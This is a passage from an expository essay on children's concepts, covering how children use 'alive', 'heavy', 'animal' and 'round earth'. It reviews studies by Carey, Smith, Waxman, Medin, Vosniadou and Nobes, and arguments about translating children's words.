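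This interpretation is very charitable. Such charity is harder to apply to Eliza than to the woman on the harbour wall, because Davidson's friend could translate the woman's "yawl" as "ketch", but no adult word translates Eliza's "not alive".

### Heavy, and heavy for its size

The word "heavy" is a second case, which researchers can test with objects a child can hold. Adults use it for both weight and density. They can say that a big wooden block is heavier than a small steel one, but also that steel is heavier than wood. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, tested 78 children aged three to nine to find out whether children have separate concepts of weight and density or a single concept.

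Smith and colleagues began with size and weight, because Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder had claimed that young children fuse the two into one concept. Some children had told Piaget and Inhelder that popcorn gets heavier when it pops. Smith and colleagues showed each child eight cubes and asked which would fit into a box, and which would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse onto a toy alligator. Half the cubes were either small and heavy or large and light, such as a steel cube of 440 grams and a Styrofoam one of 42 grams. A child with a single concept for size and weight should have made most of their errors on these cubes.

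The children made only 11 errors in 624 answers about the box. They found the bridge harder, but made errors on only 10% of the cubes whose size and weight conflicted, compared with 14% of the others. In another task, they held pairs of cylinders and said whether one was heavier. Of their wrong answers, 89% were that the two weighed the same, which is what we'd expect from a child who can't feel a small difference. The researchers concluded that even three-year-olds distinguish size from weight. So researchers who use this method to look for undifferentiated concepts don't always find them.

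They tested weight and density with the same logic. A large cylinder of a light material can outweigh a small one of a dense material, and for such a pair "Which object is heavier?" and "Which is made of the heavier stuff?" have opposite answers. A child with no concept of density should answer both questions by weight. A child with a single concept for weight and density should let density affect her answers about weight and weight affect her answers about density.

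Smith and colleagues concluded that the youngest children had no concept of density, and that by "heavy" they mainly meant how heavy a thing feels. By ages five to seven, children had developed a single concept that covered both being heavy and being heavy for one's size. The eight- and nine-year-olds distinguished weight from density.

A child could judge things heavy for their size without noticing that this differs from being heavy, because calling something heavy always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a bag can be heavy for a child but not for her father. A six-year-old may take "heavy for its size" as just one more comparison of this kind.

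The feel of the objects encourages the mixture. The researchers asked twelve adults to rate how heavy each cube felt. The 440-gram steel cube got an average rating of 101, while a much larger wooden cube of 790 grams got only 65. A child who goes by feel will judge the steel cube heavier, as the adults did, but she is wrong if by "heavier" she means what scales measure.

Other findings cast doubt on the sequence of stages. Kloos and Somerville (2001) cite a 1993 study by Kohn, who found that preschoolers understand the link between an object's density and whether it floats. Children with no concept of density should not respond to density in any task. Smith and colleagues also require that a child with an undifferentiated concept never apply its parts separately and systematically, but children may do this when they judge what floats. Kloos and colleagues (2010) argue in *Situated Naïve Physics*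 that the constraints of the task determine what children know about density. If that is right, failing a density task is evidence about the child in that situation and does not by itself show that the child lacks the concept.

### Can such beliefs all be true?

According to Smith and colleagues, Kuhn held that the parts of an undifferentiated concept form a consistent whole, and that confusion arises only when someone applies the concept to the world. A child who uses "heavy" for both weight and density would never be confused if all her blocks were the same size, because the densest block would also weigh the most.

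Suppose a six-year-old compares a steel cube with a larger wooden block. She first judges by total weight and says the wooden block is heavier. An hour later, she judges by weight for size and says the steel cube is heavier. Each answer is true on one adult measure. But if she has a single concept, she thinks she is answering the same question both times. Two things cannot each be heavier than the other, so if "heavier" has one constant meaning for her, at least one of her answers is false.

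Similarly, Eliza seems to have accepted that statues are not alive, that you can see them, and that you can't see things that are not alive. If "not alive" means the same thing each time, these three beliefs cannot all be true. Perhaps she only half believed the third, and noticed her doubt when she saw that statues contradicted it.

Carey's claim is about only some of a preschooler's beliefs, such as the belief that cars are alive, and it may well be right about those. But it cannot hold for every belief a child forms with an undifferentiated concept once the child has met cases where one part of the concept applies and another does not.

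One of Carey's own examples is harder to judge. In her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, she reports that children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs 0 grams. If they mean only felt heaviness by "weight", they are about right, since the piece feels like nothing. A question that Carey recommends to teachers could help to show whether this is what they mean. Most schoolchildren agree that if you keep halving a grain of rice, you will reach a piece that weighs 0 grams. The teacher then asks how a pile weighing 2 grams can consist of pieces that weigh nothing. A child who means felt heaviness can easily answer that many things too light to feel can be heavy together. A child who is puzzled already expects the weights of the pieces to add up, so her belief about the tiny piece is false.

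### One word with several referents

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a way for an adult to understand a child's word without finding a single translation for it. The proposal, which Carey describes, comes from "The Child as Parent of the Scientist" (1988) and builds on an account of scientific change that Kitcher (1982) had applied to genes. A word can get its referent, the thing it stands for, from a definition, a description, or likeness to certain examples. Kitcher calls the whole collection of these ways the word's reference potential. The speaker assumes that they all lead to the same thing, but they may not.

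His example is the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When he defined phlogiston that way, the word referred to nothing. But he also described how to make "dephlogisticated air", and anyone who follows the description gets oxygen, or air rich in oxygen. Some of what Priestley said about that air was therefore true.

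On this proposal, Eliza's "not alive" would have referred to being dead when she was thinking of her grandfather, and to being inanimate when she was looking at a statue. Both statements would then be true, and her only mistake would be assuming that she was talking about the same thing each time.

This explains how mother and daughter could understand each other most of the time, but it loses the point of Eliza's remark. If we replace her words with the adult words that fit each occasion, she says it is funny that statues are inanimate but visible, since Grandpa is dead and invisible, and there is nothing funny about that. Kuhn called such a translation "a disjointed text". Carey makes the same complaint about translating Priestley, for whom it mattered that everything "dephlogisticated" had something in common. Heintz (2012), in *From core cognition to intuitive theories*, explains that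 for Carey a concept gets part of its meaning from the inferences a thinker draws with it, and these inferences are lost when an adult replaces one word with two.

Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*, objects that reference potential is hard to apply to actual cases. It must be even harder to apply to a three-year-old, who cannot say whether she had a definition or an example in mind. Brigandt prefers to study which inferences and explanations a concept supports. Eliza's surprise is direct evidence of an inference, so her remark suits his method better than Kitcher's.

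Carey's own solution is for the adult to keep the child's word and explain how the child uses it, as a historian does with "phlogiston". Kuhn called this a translator's gloss. For example, an adult can say that Eliza believes statues are "not alive", and add that her phrase does not distinguish between the dead, the inanimate, the absent and the unreal. This teaches the listener a little of Eliza's language, which Carey holds is not the same as translating it.

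Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, points out that Carey has by then explained a good deal about the child's concepts in ordinary adult English. He would interpret each word separately. He thinks children share the adult concept of a baby and falsely believe that worms have no babies. Their "alive" may simply mean "active". He accepts that adults may have to coin a word to translate "dead". He also warns that if the boy's concept of a baby only partly overlaps with his mother's, we can no longer say that they disagree about whether worms have babies. Holism led to the same difficulty with the sailor and the landlubber.

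Khalidi is persuasive about the worms, since reporting the child's belief as "he thinks that worms don't have babies" loses little. He is less persuasive when he translates "alive" as "active", which fits the sun and the buttons but doesn't explain why the opposite of "alive" should cover fairies and a dead grandfather. He and Carey differ less about Eliza's remark than their conclusions suggest, because neither has an existing adult word for what Eliza believed about statues, and both would have to explain a new one.

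### How could a child acquire a concept she cannot yet think with?

Jerry Fodor thought that nobody could learn concepts in the way Carey's theory requires. He argued that learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and checking the guess against examples. But a learner can only make guesses she can already think. A child who guesses that "dead" applies to things that used to live and no longer do must already have the concepts that make up that guess. Fodor concluded that learning can change her beliefs and combine her concepts in new ways, but cannot enable her to think something she could not think before.

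If Fodor is right, Eliza could in principle already think whatever adults mean by "inanimate". And unless people lose concepts as they grow up, an adult should be able to state what she believed, perhaps as a long list joined by "or".

Carey replies that a child can learn a word before she has the concept it expresses. Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after Quine. The learner first picks up a set of words or symbols that she understands mostly by how they relate to one another. She then uses analogies and models to fill in the meanings of these placeholders.

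Learning to count shows how children might acquire a new concept. Soon after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite the number words in order, but "five" is little more than a sound that follows "four". They work out what "one" means first, "two" seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four". They take one and a half to two years after learning the list to understand how counting tells you how many things there are. Carey also describes a lesson on density in which pupils look at boxes of dots. The number of dots in each box gives them a model for weight per unit of volume before they can think about density itself.

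A supporter of Fodor will ask how a child can notice that each number word means one more than the last unless she can already think that thought. Carey has not fully answered this objection, and her account may only move the problem to a later step. But Carey is surely right that children use words for a long time before they understand them as adults do. A two-year-old who says that five comes after four may believe something about the order of the words and nothing about quantities.

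### Children's self-control and professors' hesitation

The evidence so far consists of what children say and choose, but a child may also give a wrong answer because she cannot hold back the first one that occurs to her. Psychologists study the ability to suppress a response as part of executive function, a group of skills that also includes keeping information in mind and switching between rules.

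In a study that Carey and colleagues summarise, Zaitchik, Iqbal and Carey interviewed 79 children aged five to seven about what is alive, what happens when someone dies, and what the parts of the body do. The children also played two computer games. In one, they had to press a button on the same side as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower, with hearts and flowers appearing in random order. Children who did better at the games also understood biology better, even after the researchers allowed for differences in vocabulary.

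Carey and colleagues offer two explanations. Children may need executive function to build the new concepts, for example because they have to hold two conflicting thoughts in mind to notice a problem like Eliza's. Or they may need it only to express what they already understand. On the second explanation, a child who says that the sun is alive may know better and fail to stop herself. We can't tell from the correlation which children have a different concept of life and which only answered hastily.

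In a later study, 82 six-year-olds had two lessons on how the organs work together. The lessons never used the words "alive" or "dead", yet the children's answers about life and death improved. Children with better executive function improved more, although they were no better at learning odd facts, such as where a cricket's ears are. Carey and colleagues consider this strong evidence that children need executive function to build the new concepts. The results are good evidence that the answers about life belong to a larger system of ideas, but they don't fully exclude the other explanation. The children might all have learned the same biology and differed in how well they could suppress their old answers. Executive function would then make no difference to learning where a cricket's ears are, because children have no old answer to suppress.

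Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) looked for the same difficulty in adults. According to Carey and colleagues, college students who had to answer quickly made the same errors as young children, saying that some moving or active things are alive and that plants are not. Biology professors did not make these errors, but they took longer to say that a tree is alive than that a dog is, and longer to say that the sun is not alive than that a table is not.

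The delay is no reason to think that biology professors half believe that trees are lifeless. They answered correctly, and they have spent their careers reasoning and acting on the fact that plants live. Carey and colleagues think the delay occurred because the professors had to suppress a response left over from childhood. That is possible, but a tree may also just be a less typical example of a living thing than a dog, and people are slower with untypical examples of most things. Response times alone cannot show whether the professors still have a childhood concept or have only one concept, some examples of which come to mind more easily.

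The students' case is less clear. When hurried, they may have made errors out of the same habit that produces a child's answers, but they would presumably have corrected themselves given time, and what they say after thinking is better evidence of what they believe. For some older people, more time may not help. Zaitchik and Solomon found that patients with early Alzheimer's disease, and some healthy elderly people, were more likely than young adults to say that things like the sun are alive. Yet in a follow-up study, healthy elderly people did as well as young adults in interviews about death and the body. If a healthy elderly person says that the sun is alive, her account of what happens when someone dies is a better guide to her concept of life than that answer is.

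## Asking about life in other words and other languages

If a child's answer about what is "alive" is a poor guide to her concept of life, an interviewer can instead ask what grows or what can die. Leddon, Waxman and Medin (2008), in *Unmasking “Alive”*, note that nearly all earlier studies had relied on the word "alive". It applies to every living thing, but speakers mostly use it for people and animals. When they asked less ambiguous questions instead, children readily grouped plants with people and animals. They concluded that these children already had some grasp of a concept that covers all living things, and that asking about "alive" had kept researchers from seeing it.

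### One set of cards, three words

The same research group compared the words in English and Indonesian. For *Naming Practices and the Acquisition of Key Biological Concepts*, Anggoro, Waxman and Medin (2008) tested 179 English-speaking children in and around Chicago and 140 Indonesian-speaking children in Jakarta, aged about four, six and nine. Each child sorted seventeen picture cards showing a person, six animals, three plants, four natural things (the sun, clouds, water and rocks), a bicycle, scissors and a pencil.

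The children first sorted the cards into a pile of things that are alive and a pile of things that are not. The experimenter then shuffled the cards and asked the children to sort them again by whether the things could die, and again by whether they could grow. Nearly all the six- and nine-year-olds put the person and the animals in the "alive" pile. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for the plants and for the natural things.

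| Age and language | Plants: alive | Plants: die | Plants: grow | Natural things: alive | Natural things: die | Natural things: grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, English | 50 | 63 | 83 | 33 | 12 | 19 |
| 4, Indonesian | 51 | 46 | 70 | 27 | 14 | 27 |
| 6, English | 57 | 77 | 92 | 38 | 3 | 14 |
| 6, Indonesian | 55 | 68 | 83 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 9, English | 72 | 95 | 96 | 25 | 13 | 23 |
| 9, Indonesian | 94 | 96 | 99 | 12 | 2 | 2 |

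The English-speaking six-year-olds are the most useful group for interpreting a child who says that clouds are alive. They said that the natural things were alive 38% of the time, but that they could die only 3% of the time. These are group averages, but even if every "can die" answer came from a child who also called the thing alive, 35 of every 38 "alive" answers came from children who said that the same thing could not die. So very few of these six-year-olds can have thought that clouds are alive in the way dogs are, unless they also thought that some living things never die.

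A child might well think that about the sun. The answers about growing are less open to this doubt. By the same arithmetic, at least 24 of the 38 "alive" answers came from children who denied that the thing grows. Some of those who said it does grow may have meant only that clouds get bigger. At age nine, the gap between "alive" and "grow" disappears for the natural things, so the comparison no longer helps there.

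The answers about plants are odd in the opposite way. At least 23% of answers from English-speaking nine-year-olds classed a plant as something that can die but not as something that is alive. This is contradictory if the words have their adult meanings, since only something alive can die, but it is consistent if the child uses "alive" only for people and animals.

The children always sorted by "alive" first, so practice may explain why they did better with the later words. Anggoro, Waxman and Medin's earlier conference paper, *The Effects of Naming Practices on Children’s Understanding of Living Things*, gives some reason to doubt this. In that version the children also sorted by whether things need food. The English speakers sorted fewer cards correctly by "alive" than by any of the other three questions, but the Indonesian speakers, who had the same practice, did about equally well on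 all four.

### Two meanings of "animal"

English speakers use "animal" for a category that includes people, as in "Animals have babies", and for a narrower one that excludes them, as in "Don't eat like an animal". Indonesian has separate nouns for humans (*manusia*), other animals (*hewan*) and plants (*tumbuhan*), and a phrase for all living things (*makhluk hidup*), but no noun that covers just people and other animals.

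Anggoro and colleagues showed children a photograph of a person and asked, "Could you call this an 'animal'?" Among English speakers, 14% of six-year-olds and 38% of nine-year-olds said yes, compared with 2% and 4% of Indonesian speakers at the same ages.

The double meaning can make children seem illogical. In *One animal among many?*, Leddon, Waxman and colleagues found that American nine- and ten-year-olds mostly agreed that humans are mammals and that mammals are animals, but denied that humans are animals. The researchers call this a violation of logic, and it may be, but a child would not have contradicted herself if she took "animals" in the wide sense when she heard about mammals and in the narrow sense when she heard about humans.

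Anggoro and colleagues think that this double meaning also explains the trouble with "alive". Children prefer each word to name one category. An English-speaking child therefore keeps "animal" for creatures other than people and takes "alive" to mean people and animals. She then leaves plants out of the "alive" pile, even if she knows that they grow and die. The Indonesian word for "animal" doesn't have this double meaning, so Indonesian children should learn more easily that plants are alive.

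The nine-year-olds behaved as predicted. More than 80% of the Indonesian speakers put all the living things and nothing else in the "alive" pile, allowing for one card wrongly included and one wrongly left out. The English speakers were split about evenly among that pile, a pile of people and animals, and a pile that also included natural things such as the sun. This was not because they knew less about plants, since across all ages English-speaking children were more likely than Indonesian-speaking children to say that plants grow and die.

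The two meanings of "animal" cannot be the whole explanation. At four and six, children in Jakarta left plants out of the "alive" pile as often as children in Chicago did, although the Indonesian word for "animal" does not have both meanings. The theory also doesn't explain why children call the sun or a cloud alive. A child who takes "alive" to cover people and animals should leave clouds out, yet the English speakers called the natural things alive more often than the Indonesian speakers did. "Active", the translation discussed earlier, fits clouds better.

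School may account for some of the difference at age nine. The Indonesian phrase for living things, *makhluk hidup*, contains *hidup*, the word for "alive", so a lesson that calls trees *makhluk hidup* also teaches children that *hidup* applies to trees. "Living thing" gives English-speaking children a less direct hint. Anggoro and colleagues propose looking at Czech, which has one noun for animals including people (*živočich*) and another for animals excluding people (*zvíře*). If the double meaning of "animal" misleads English-speaking children, Czech children should have less trouble with "alive".

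### What parents say to small children

Children learn most of their words from the people around them, who seldom call a plant alive. Leddon, Waxman and Medin (2011), in *What does it mean to ‘live’ and ‘die’?*, searched recordings of eight American and five Indonesian children, aged one to six, talking with their parents at home. The recordings contained about one and a half million words in each language.

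American adults used "alive" only 36 times. Half of these uses were about animals and 17% were about people. Four were about plants, all of them while someone was reading a book to the child. The children said "alive" 26 times, never about a plant. "Live" was much more common but no more helpful, because 92% of the time it meant "reside", as in "live in Chicago". Adults applied "die" to plants more often, in a fifth of its 76 uses.

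Indonesian adults said *hidup* ("alive") 73 times, never about a plant. The word can also mean that a lamp or a television is on. Adults and children said *mati* ("die") 904 times. More than a third of those uses meant "off", and hardly any were about plants. This fits one difference in the sorting task, where English-speaking four-year-olds said that plants can die 63% of the time and Indonesian-speaking four-year-olds said so 46% of the time.

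Leddon and her colleagues do not claim that the parents' speech caused the children's answers. The study included only five Indonesian families, so the absence of plants from their talk could be partly chance. And if parents' speech were all that mattered, Indonesian nine-year-olds should still have trouble with plants, but they put plants in the "alive" pile 94% of the time. They must have learned this from something else, such as school or books.

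The study makes it harder to say that a child who denies that trees are alive is simply misusing English. The researchers also interviewed two graduate students, both native speakers, who reported that the most prominent meaning of "alive" has to do with activity or animacy, as in "look alive!" Two people are a small sample, but the recordings support what they said. The child's meaning of "alive" may be close to the one her parents normally use when they talk to her, even though they would correct her if she asked them about trees.

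### Where adults call more things alive

In some communities, a child who calls the sun alive agrees with the adults around her. In *Core knowledge, Naming and the Acquisition of the Fundamental (Folk)biologic Concept ‘Alive’*, Waxman and Medin gave the card-sorting task to children in Chenalhó, Mexico, who speak the Mayan language Tzotzil. Their community considers certain natural things alive, including the sun and water. Tzotzil has no word covering both people and animals, so if only names mattered, these children should have sorted like the Indonesians.

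From the age of four or five, many of the children put natural things such as the sun, clouds and water in the "alive" pile along with animals and plants. But when they sorted by "grow" and "die", those who followed any clear pattern mostly picked out people, animals and plants. They seem to have learned a wider use of "alive" without coming to think that the sun grows or could die. At nine or ten, some began to leave the natural things out of the "alive" pile too. Waxman and Medin had not yet tested adults, so it is unclear whether these children were moving towards adult usage or away from it.

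The Menominee, a Native American people in Wisconsin, may offer a similar case. Medin, ojalehto and colleagues (2014), in *Relations*, suggest that some non-Western cultures may count rocks and water as animate. They describe the Menominee and other Indigenous peoples of the Americas as sharing a view of nature in which everything is connected and people may regard nonhumans as persons in their own right. They do not report asking Menominee adults whether rocks are alive. They admit that their studies of how people relate living things to one another left out things like rocks and water, perhaps because the researchers thought them irrelevant.

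Menominee children mostly speak English at home, so the question is what they mean by the English word "alive." In *One animal among many?*, 10% of the Menominee five- and six-year-olds agreed that bikes are alive, compared with 19% of rural European American children and 21% of children in Chicago. None of the older Menominee children agreed. The Menominee children therefore don't call everything alive, but the interviewers did not ask about rocks or water.

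Suppose a Menominee woman says that a rock is alive. A biology teacher could fairly tell her she is wrong if she expected the rock to feed, grow and die. But if she denies all of that, as the Tzotzil-speaking children mostly did for the sun, she does not mean by "alive" what the teacher means. If the people she grew up with use the word as she does, it is also odd to correct her by the usage of a city three hours away, since her meaning is the public one where she lives.

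It is fairer to say that she means something else by "alive", but her belief could still be false. She may mean that the rock is a person and cares how people treat it. If so, the teacher, who thinks that rocks have no minds, disagrees with her about rocks, though not about their biology. Translating her "alive" as "important to us" would make her sentence true by hiding that disagreement. It would be better to ask her whether the rock notices anything, since she, unlike a three-year-old, can explain at length what she means.

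Some children may know both uses of the word. Medin and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which Native American children in the Chicago area sorted animals, plants and natural things differently depending on whether they were asked to answer as an elder would or as a science teacher would. A child who calls a rock alive when she talks to her grandmother but not in a science lesson has not necessarily changed her mind about the rock. But when a child sorts things as an elder would, she shows what she thinks elders believe, which may not be what she believes herself.

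### Is the concept hidden or missing?

Leddon, Waxman and Medin think young children have a concept of living things that the word "alive" does not bring out. Carey thinks preschoolers do not have the concept yet. Zaitchik, Iqbal and Carey (2014), in *The Effect of Executive Function on Biological Reasoning in Young Children*, say that children acquire it only when they understand a living body as a system that uses air, food and water to stay alive.

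From Carey's point of view, a child can sort pictures correctly by "grow" without having the adult concept of a living thing. She may put people, animals and plants in one pile knowing only that each of them grows. Her pile would match an adult's pile of living things, but the two concepts could still differ, just as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" differ in meaning but pick out the same animals. The four-year-olds also made mistakes in sorting, and the English speakers among them put plants in the "grow" pile 83% of the time but animals only 61% of the time.

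Zaitchik and colleagues also object that young children misunderstand "die". Asked what it means, preschoolers often answer that it is to stop doing things, to become invisible or to go away. But when the English-speaking children sorted the cards, they apparently used "die" in a sense closer to the adult one than these definitions suggest. Clouds often go away, and the sun does every evening, yet the six-year-olds hardly ever said that the natural things can die, and even the four-year-olds said so only 12% of the time.

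If the six-year-olds who had lessons on the organs already had the concept of life and had only attached "alive" to the wrong category, it is hard to see why lessons that never used the word improved their answers about life. Perhaps the lessons made them think of bodies, which helped them guess what the interviewer was asking about. Interviewers in the 2014 study also asked about each object, "Is it alive? Is it a living thing?" The second question gives a child who misunderstands "alive" another chance, but she may still answer the question she thinks she understands.

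The two sides disagree less about six-year-olds than their conclusions suggest. Zaitchik and colleagues say that the new understanding of life first appears at six or seven on average, and as early as four or five in some children. Anggoro and colleagues found that by age six, when children sorted things by "grow" or "die", the most common result was a pile of all the living things and nothing else. Both could be right about the same child. At nine, the case for blaming children's mistakes on the word "alive" is strong, because English-speaking children who say that plants grow and die still often deny that they are alive, at an age when Carey would expect most of them to have the concept.

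The dispute is therefore mainly about four- and five-year-olds, and a method that Medin and colleagues describe could help. An experimenter tells children that a puppet calls both a person and a dog "blickets", then asks what else the puppet would call a blicket. Five-year-olds extended the word to other animals but not to plants or objects, while three-year-olds answered at chance. The puppet could instead use the word for a dog and a dandelion. A four-year-old who extended it to a fish and a tree but not to a cloud or a bicycle would be grouping living things without relying on the word "alive".

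Carey could still reply that the child was only grouping things that grow. To test this, the experimenter would have to show the child something unfamiliar, such as a sea sponge, tell her only that it grows, and ask whether it needs food and whether it can die. If she says yes to both, but not for a growing pile of sand, she already connects growing, feeding and dying much as adults do, and her trouble with "alive" is largely trouble with the word. If she has to learn each of these facts separately for each new thing, Carey is right about her.

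## Children who agree that the earth is round

An adult who hears a child say that the sun is alive notices that something needs explaining. If he asks her what shape the earth is and she says "round", he notices nothing odd, because he would have said the same. But she may be picturing a flat disc, like a pancake. Her belief would then be false even though her answer sounds true, and interpreting her charitably won't help him discover this, because he already takes her to be right.

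She isn't misusing the word, either. English speakers call coins and plates round as well as balls, so telling her that the earth is round doesn't tell her whether it is shaped like a disc or a ball.

### An earth that is round and has an edge

Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, asked sixty American children in the first, third and fifth grades about the shape of the earth. Vosniadou had already published some of the answers in *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy* (1989). Vosniadou distinguishes factual questions, which children can answer by repeating what they have heard, from generative questions, which they probably haven't met before and have to work out.

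Nearly all the children answered the factual question "What is the shape of the earth?" with "round" or "a circle", and drew a circle when the interviewer asked for a picture. As Vosniadou points out, a child may say "circle" because she means a flat disc, or because she doesn't know the word "sphere". The drawing is no clearer, because a ball and a disc both look like a circle on paper.

The generative questions were whether you would ever reach the edge of the earth if you walked for many days, and whether the earth has an edge. Sixty percent of the six-year-olds and 20% of the eight-year-olds said that it has one. The interviewers also asked why the earth we live on is flat when the one the child had made was round. Some children replied that we live on flat ground inside the earth, or that there are two earths.

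Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that many of these children were not contradicting themselves. Each had a mental model, a picture of the earth that she could consult when a new question came up, and it differed from the adult one. The summary *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat* lists the models with the number of children who had each:

| Model | How the child pictures the earth | Children |
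|---|---|---|
| Sphere | A ball with people living all around it | 23 |
| Flattened sphere | A ball that is flat where people live | 4 |
| Hollow sphere | A ball with people on flat ground inside it | 12 |
| Two earths | A ball in the sky, and flat ground where people live | 8 |
| Disc | Flat and circular | 1 |
| Rectangle | Flat with corners | 1 |

The other eleven children fitted no single model.

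In *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994), Vosniadou and Brewer explain that children interpret what adults tell them using a few presuppositions, such as that unsupported things fall. A child who also takes the ground to be flat, and then hears that the earth is a ball, has to reconcile the two. Vosniadou's best argument for this is that no adult teaches children that there are two earths or that people live inside a ball. The children must have worked these ideas out themselves, either before or during the interview.

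### How "round" comes to mean round like a pancake

Suppose a six-year-old says the earth is round and draws a circle. So far, the interviewer has no reason to doubt that she is thinking of a ball. Then she says that if you walked for many days, you would come to the edge and could fall off. A ball has no edge, so either her beliefs conflict or she is thinking of something round that has an edge, like a pancake. The more charitable interpretation is now that she thinks the earth is a disc.

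Her answers also fit other models. She might picture a ball with a flat top, which has a rim. Or she might believe in two earths, and describe the ball in the sky when asked about shape but think of the ground under her feet when asked about walking. To tell these models apart, the interviewer has to ask where people live, or let her choose between a ball, a ball with its top cut off and a plate.

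Vosniadou and Brewer put only one of the sixty children in the disc group, so the pancake-shaped earth was rare even by their own count. It was probably more common among younger children. Vosniadou also tested 46 children aged two to five, and 42% of the four- to five-year-olds drew some kind of flat earth.

The children with other models may agree with adults about what "round" means. A child who puts people inside a hollow ball can use both "earth" and "round" as adults do, and have a false belief about where people live. A child who describes two earths may instead mean something different by "earth". The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses one of the children, Darcy, who said that the earth is round. When the experimenter used "earth" to mean the ground, Darcy admitted that it is not round in that sense, but then insisted again that the earth is round. Ingold thinks she was entirely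 consistent, because children like her use "earth" for the ball and "ground" for the flat place where people live.

If he is right, an adult can accept both of Darcy's statements. The planet is round, and the ground around a house is flat enough. Her mistake, if she made one, was to think that the ground is not part of the planet, which neither statement mentions. She may have known that it is, and meant only that it looks flat from close up, as any adult would. An interviewer might find out by asking her whether a hole dug deep enough in the garden would come out on the other side of the round earth, but not by asking again about the earth's shape.

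### Plastic models and a different result

Other psychologists doubt that most of these models exist outside the interviews. Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, interviewed 167 children aged four to eight in east London. They put three green plastic models in front of each child, a ball, a ball with a flat top and a disc, and asked which showed how the world really is. They then asked whether you would fall off the edge if you walked for many days, whether people can live all over the world, and whether the sky is all around it or only on top. This table gives the percentage of correct answers at each age:

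| Answer | 4–5 years | 6–7 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is like the ball | 63 | 91 | 98 |
| You can't fall off | 68 | 62 | 70 |
| People can live all over | 53 | 69 | 90 |
| The sky is all around | 31 | 60 | 66 |

Most of the four- and five-year-olds chose the ball over the disc, so most do not seem to think the earth is shaped like a pancake.

Nobes and colleagues then asked whether each child's four answers belonged together. If a child consults a model, her answers should form one of a few patterns. If she has only picked up separate facts, knowing one answer shouldn't help to predict another. In the whole group, 85.0% chose the ball, 66.7% said that you can't fall off, 71.3% said that people can live all over, and 53.0% said that the sky is all around. If the answers were unrelated, the proportion of children with all four right would be about

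0.850 × 0.667 × 0.713 × 0.530 = 0.21.

Of the 162 children with a full set of answers, 44 (27%) got all four right. Altogether, 36% of the children gave a pattern that matched one of Vosniadou and Brewer's models, and chance alone would have produced 31%. One child gave the complete flat-earth pattern. No child used both the ball and the disc to show two earths.

Vosniadou and Brewer had fitted 49 of their 60 children (82%) to a model. Nobes and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Vosniadou and Brewer's method. Vosniadou and Brewer drew up the models with the help of the answers they then classified, and they allowed each child one answer inconsistent with her model. Nobes and colleagues point out that if they had treated their own six most common patterns as models, they could have claimed that 77% of their children had one, although unrelated answers would have given the same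 figure.

This criticism casts serious doubt on the exact numbers in Vosniadou and Brewer's count, but it is weaker evidence that children have no models at all. Nearly every eight-year-old chose the ball, so patterns involving the other two shapes could hardly appear at that age. The four- and five-year-olds are a better test, and their answers fitted the chance pattern least closely. Nobes and colleagues themselves allow that these answers may have some modest coherence. Children could use two of the plastic models, but they were asked to point to "the model", which does little to encourage a child to show two earths.

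### Astronomers who failed the test

If the original questions were confusing, people who know the earth's shape should also give odd answers. In *Adults' representations of the earth* (2007), Nobes and Panagiotaki gave the task to adults, and some drew flat, double or hollow earths. The adults' comments suggested that they had trouble with words such as "earth", "sky" and "edge", and with fitting people and sky into one flat picture. When Nobes and Panagiotaki reworded the questions in *Mental models or methodological artefacts?* (2009), far fewer adults gave such answers.

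Some of those adults may really have been confused about the earth. So Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki tested 27 professional astronomers and 17 astronomy students and postdocs at the observatories of Paris and Toulouse, in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle* (2022). Many gave seemingly contradictory answers to the same question. Even when the researchers counted only each person's most scientific answers, they scored fewer than half of the astronomers as having a coherent scientific model of the earth.

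The astronomers did not believe that people live inside a ball. Their odd answers hid their agreement with everyone else, just as a child's "round" can hide a disagreement. We know they agreed because they have shown in many other ways that they know the earth's shape, but a six-year-old has no such record. The result therefore shows that the question alone can produce an odd answer, but not that it produced the children's answers.

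Rewording the questions for children makes a better test. According to Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki, in a 2009 experiment one group of six- and seven-year-olds did the original task and another group did a clearer version. Children doing the clearer version had to pretend to be astronauts far away in space and answer the question "What does the earth look like from your spaceship?" They gave much more scientific answers than the first group, and did better than the astronomers had on the original task.

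The spaceship improves the question by making clear which "earth" the interviewer means. But a child who believes in two earths can also answer "round", because she already thinks that the earth in the sky is a ball. The interviewer still has to find out whether she thinks that her own house is on that ball.

### Vosniadou's reply

Vosniadou and her colleagues answered their critics in *Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy* (2004), which tested 72 first- and third-graders in Athens, some with open questions and some with a choice of answers. With open questions, most children's answers again fitted one of a few consistent models. The two methods gave different results, and the researchers concluded that the methods draw on different forms of knowledge. A child who can pick out the right answer may not be able to produce it or reason from it.

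Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki (2005), in *Reconsidering the role of artifacts in reasoning*, interviewed 44 children, who first drew the earth and modelled it in play-dough, then answered questions with a globe in front of them. Many based some answers on the globe and others on what they had thought before, apparently without noticing. The researchers think that a child without a globe can adjust her idea of the earth to fit her other beliefs, but she can't adjust a globe, so her answers become inconsistent.

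Both sides therefore expect inconsistent answers when a child is shown a ball or a globe, but they disagree about what the child thought before seeing it. Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Children's representations of the earth*, tested 59 six-year-olds, varying the type of question and the use of drawings or solid models. Methods like Vosniadou's again produced answers that looked like naïve models, while other methods produced answers that looked like fragments. Baldy criticizes both approaches, because open questions and drawings are hard to interpret, and a child can pick out the right picture without understanding it.

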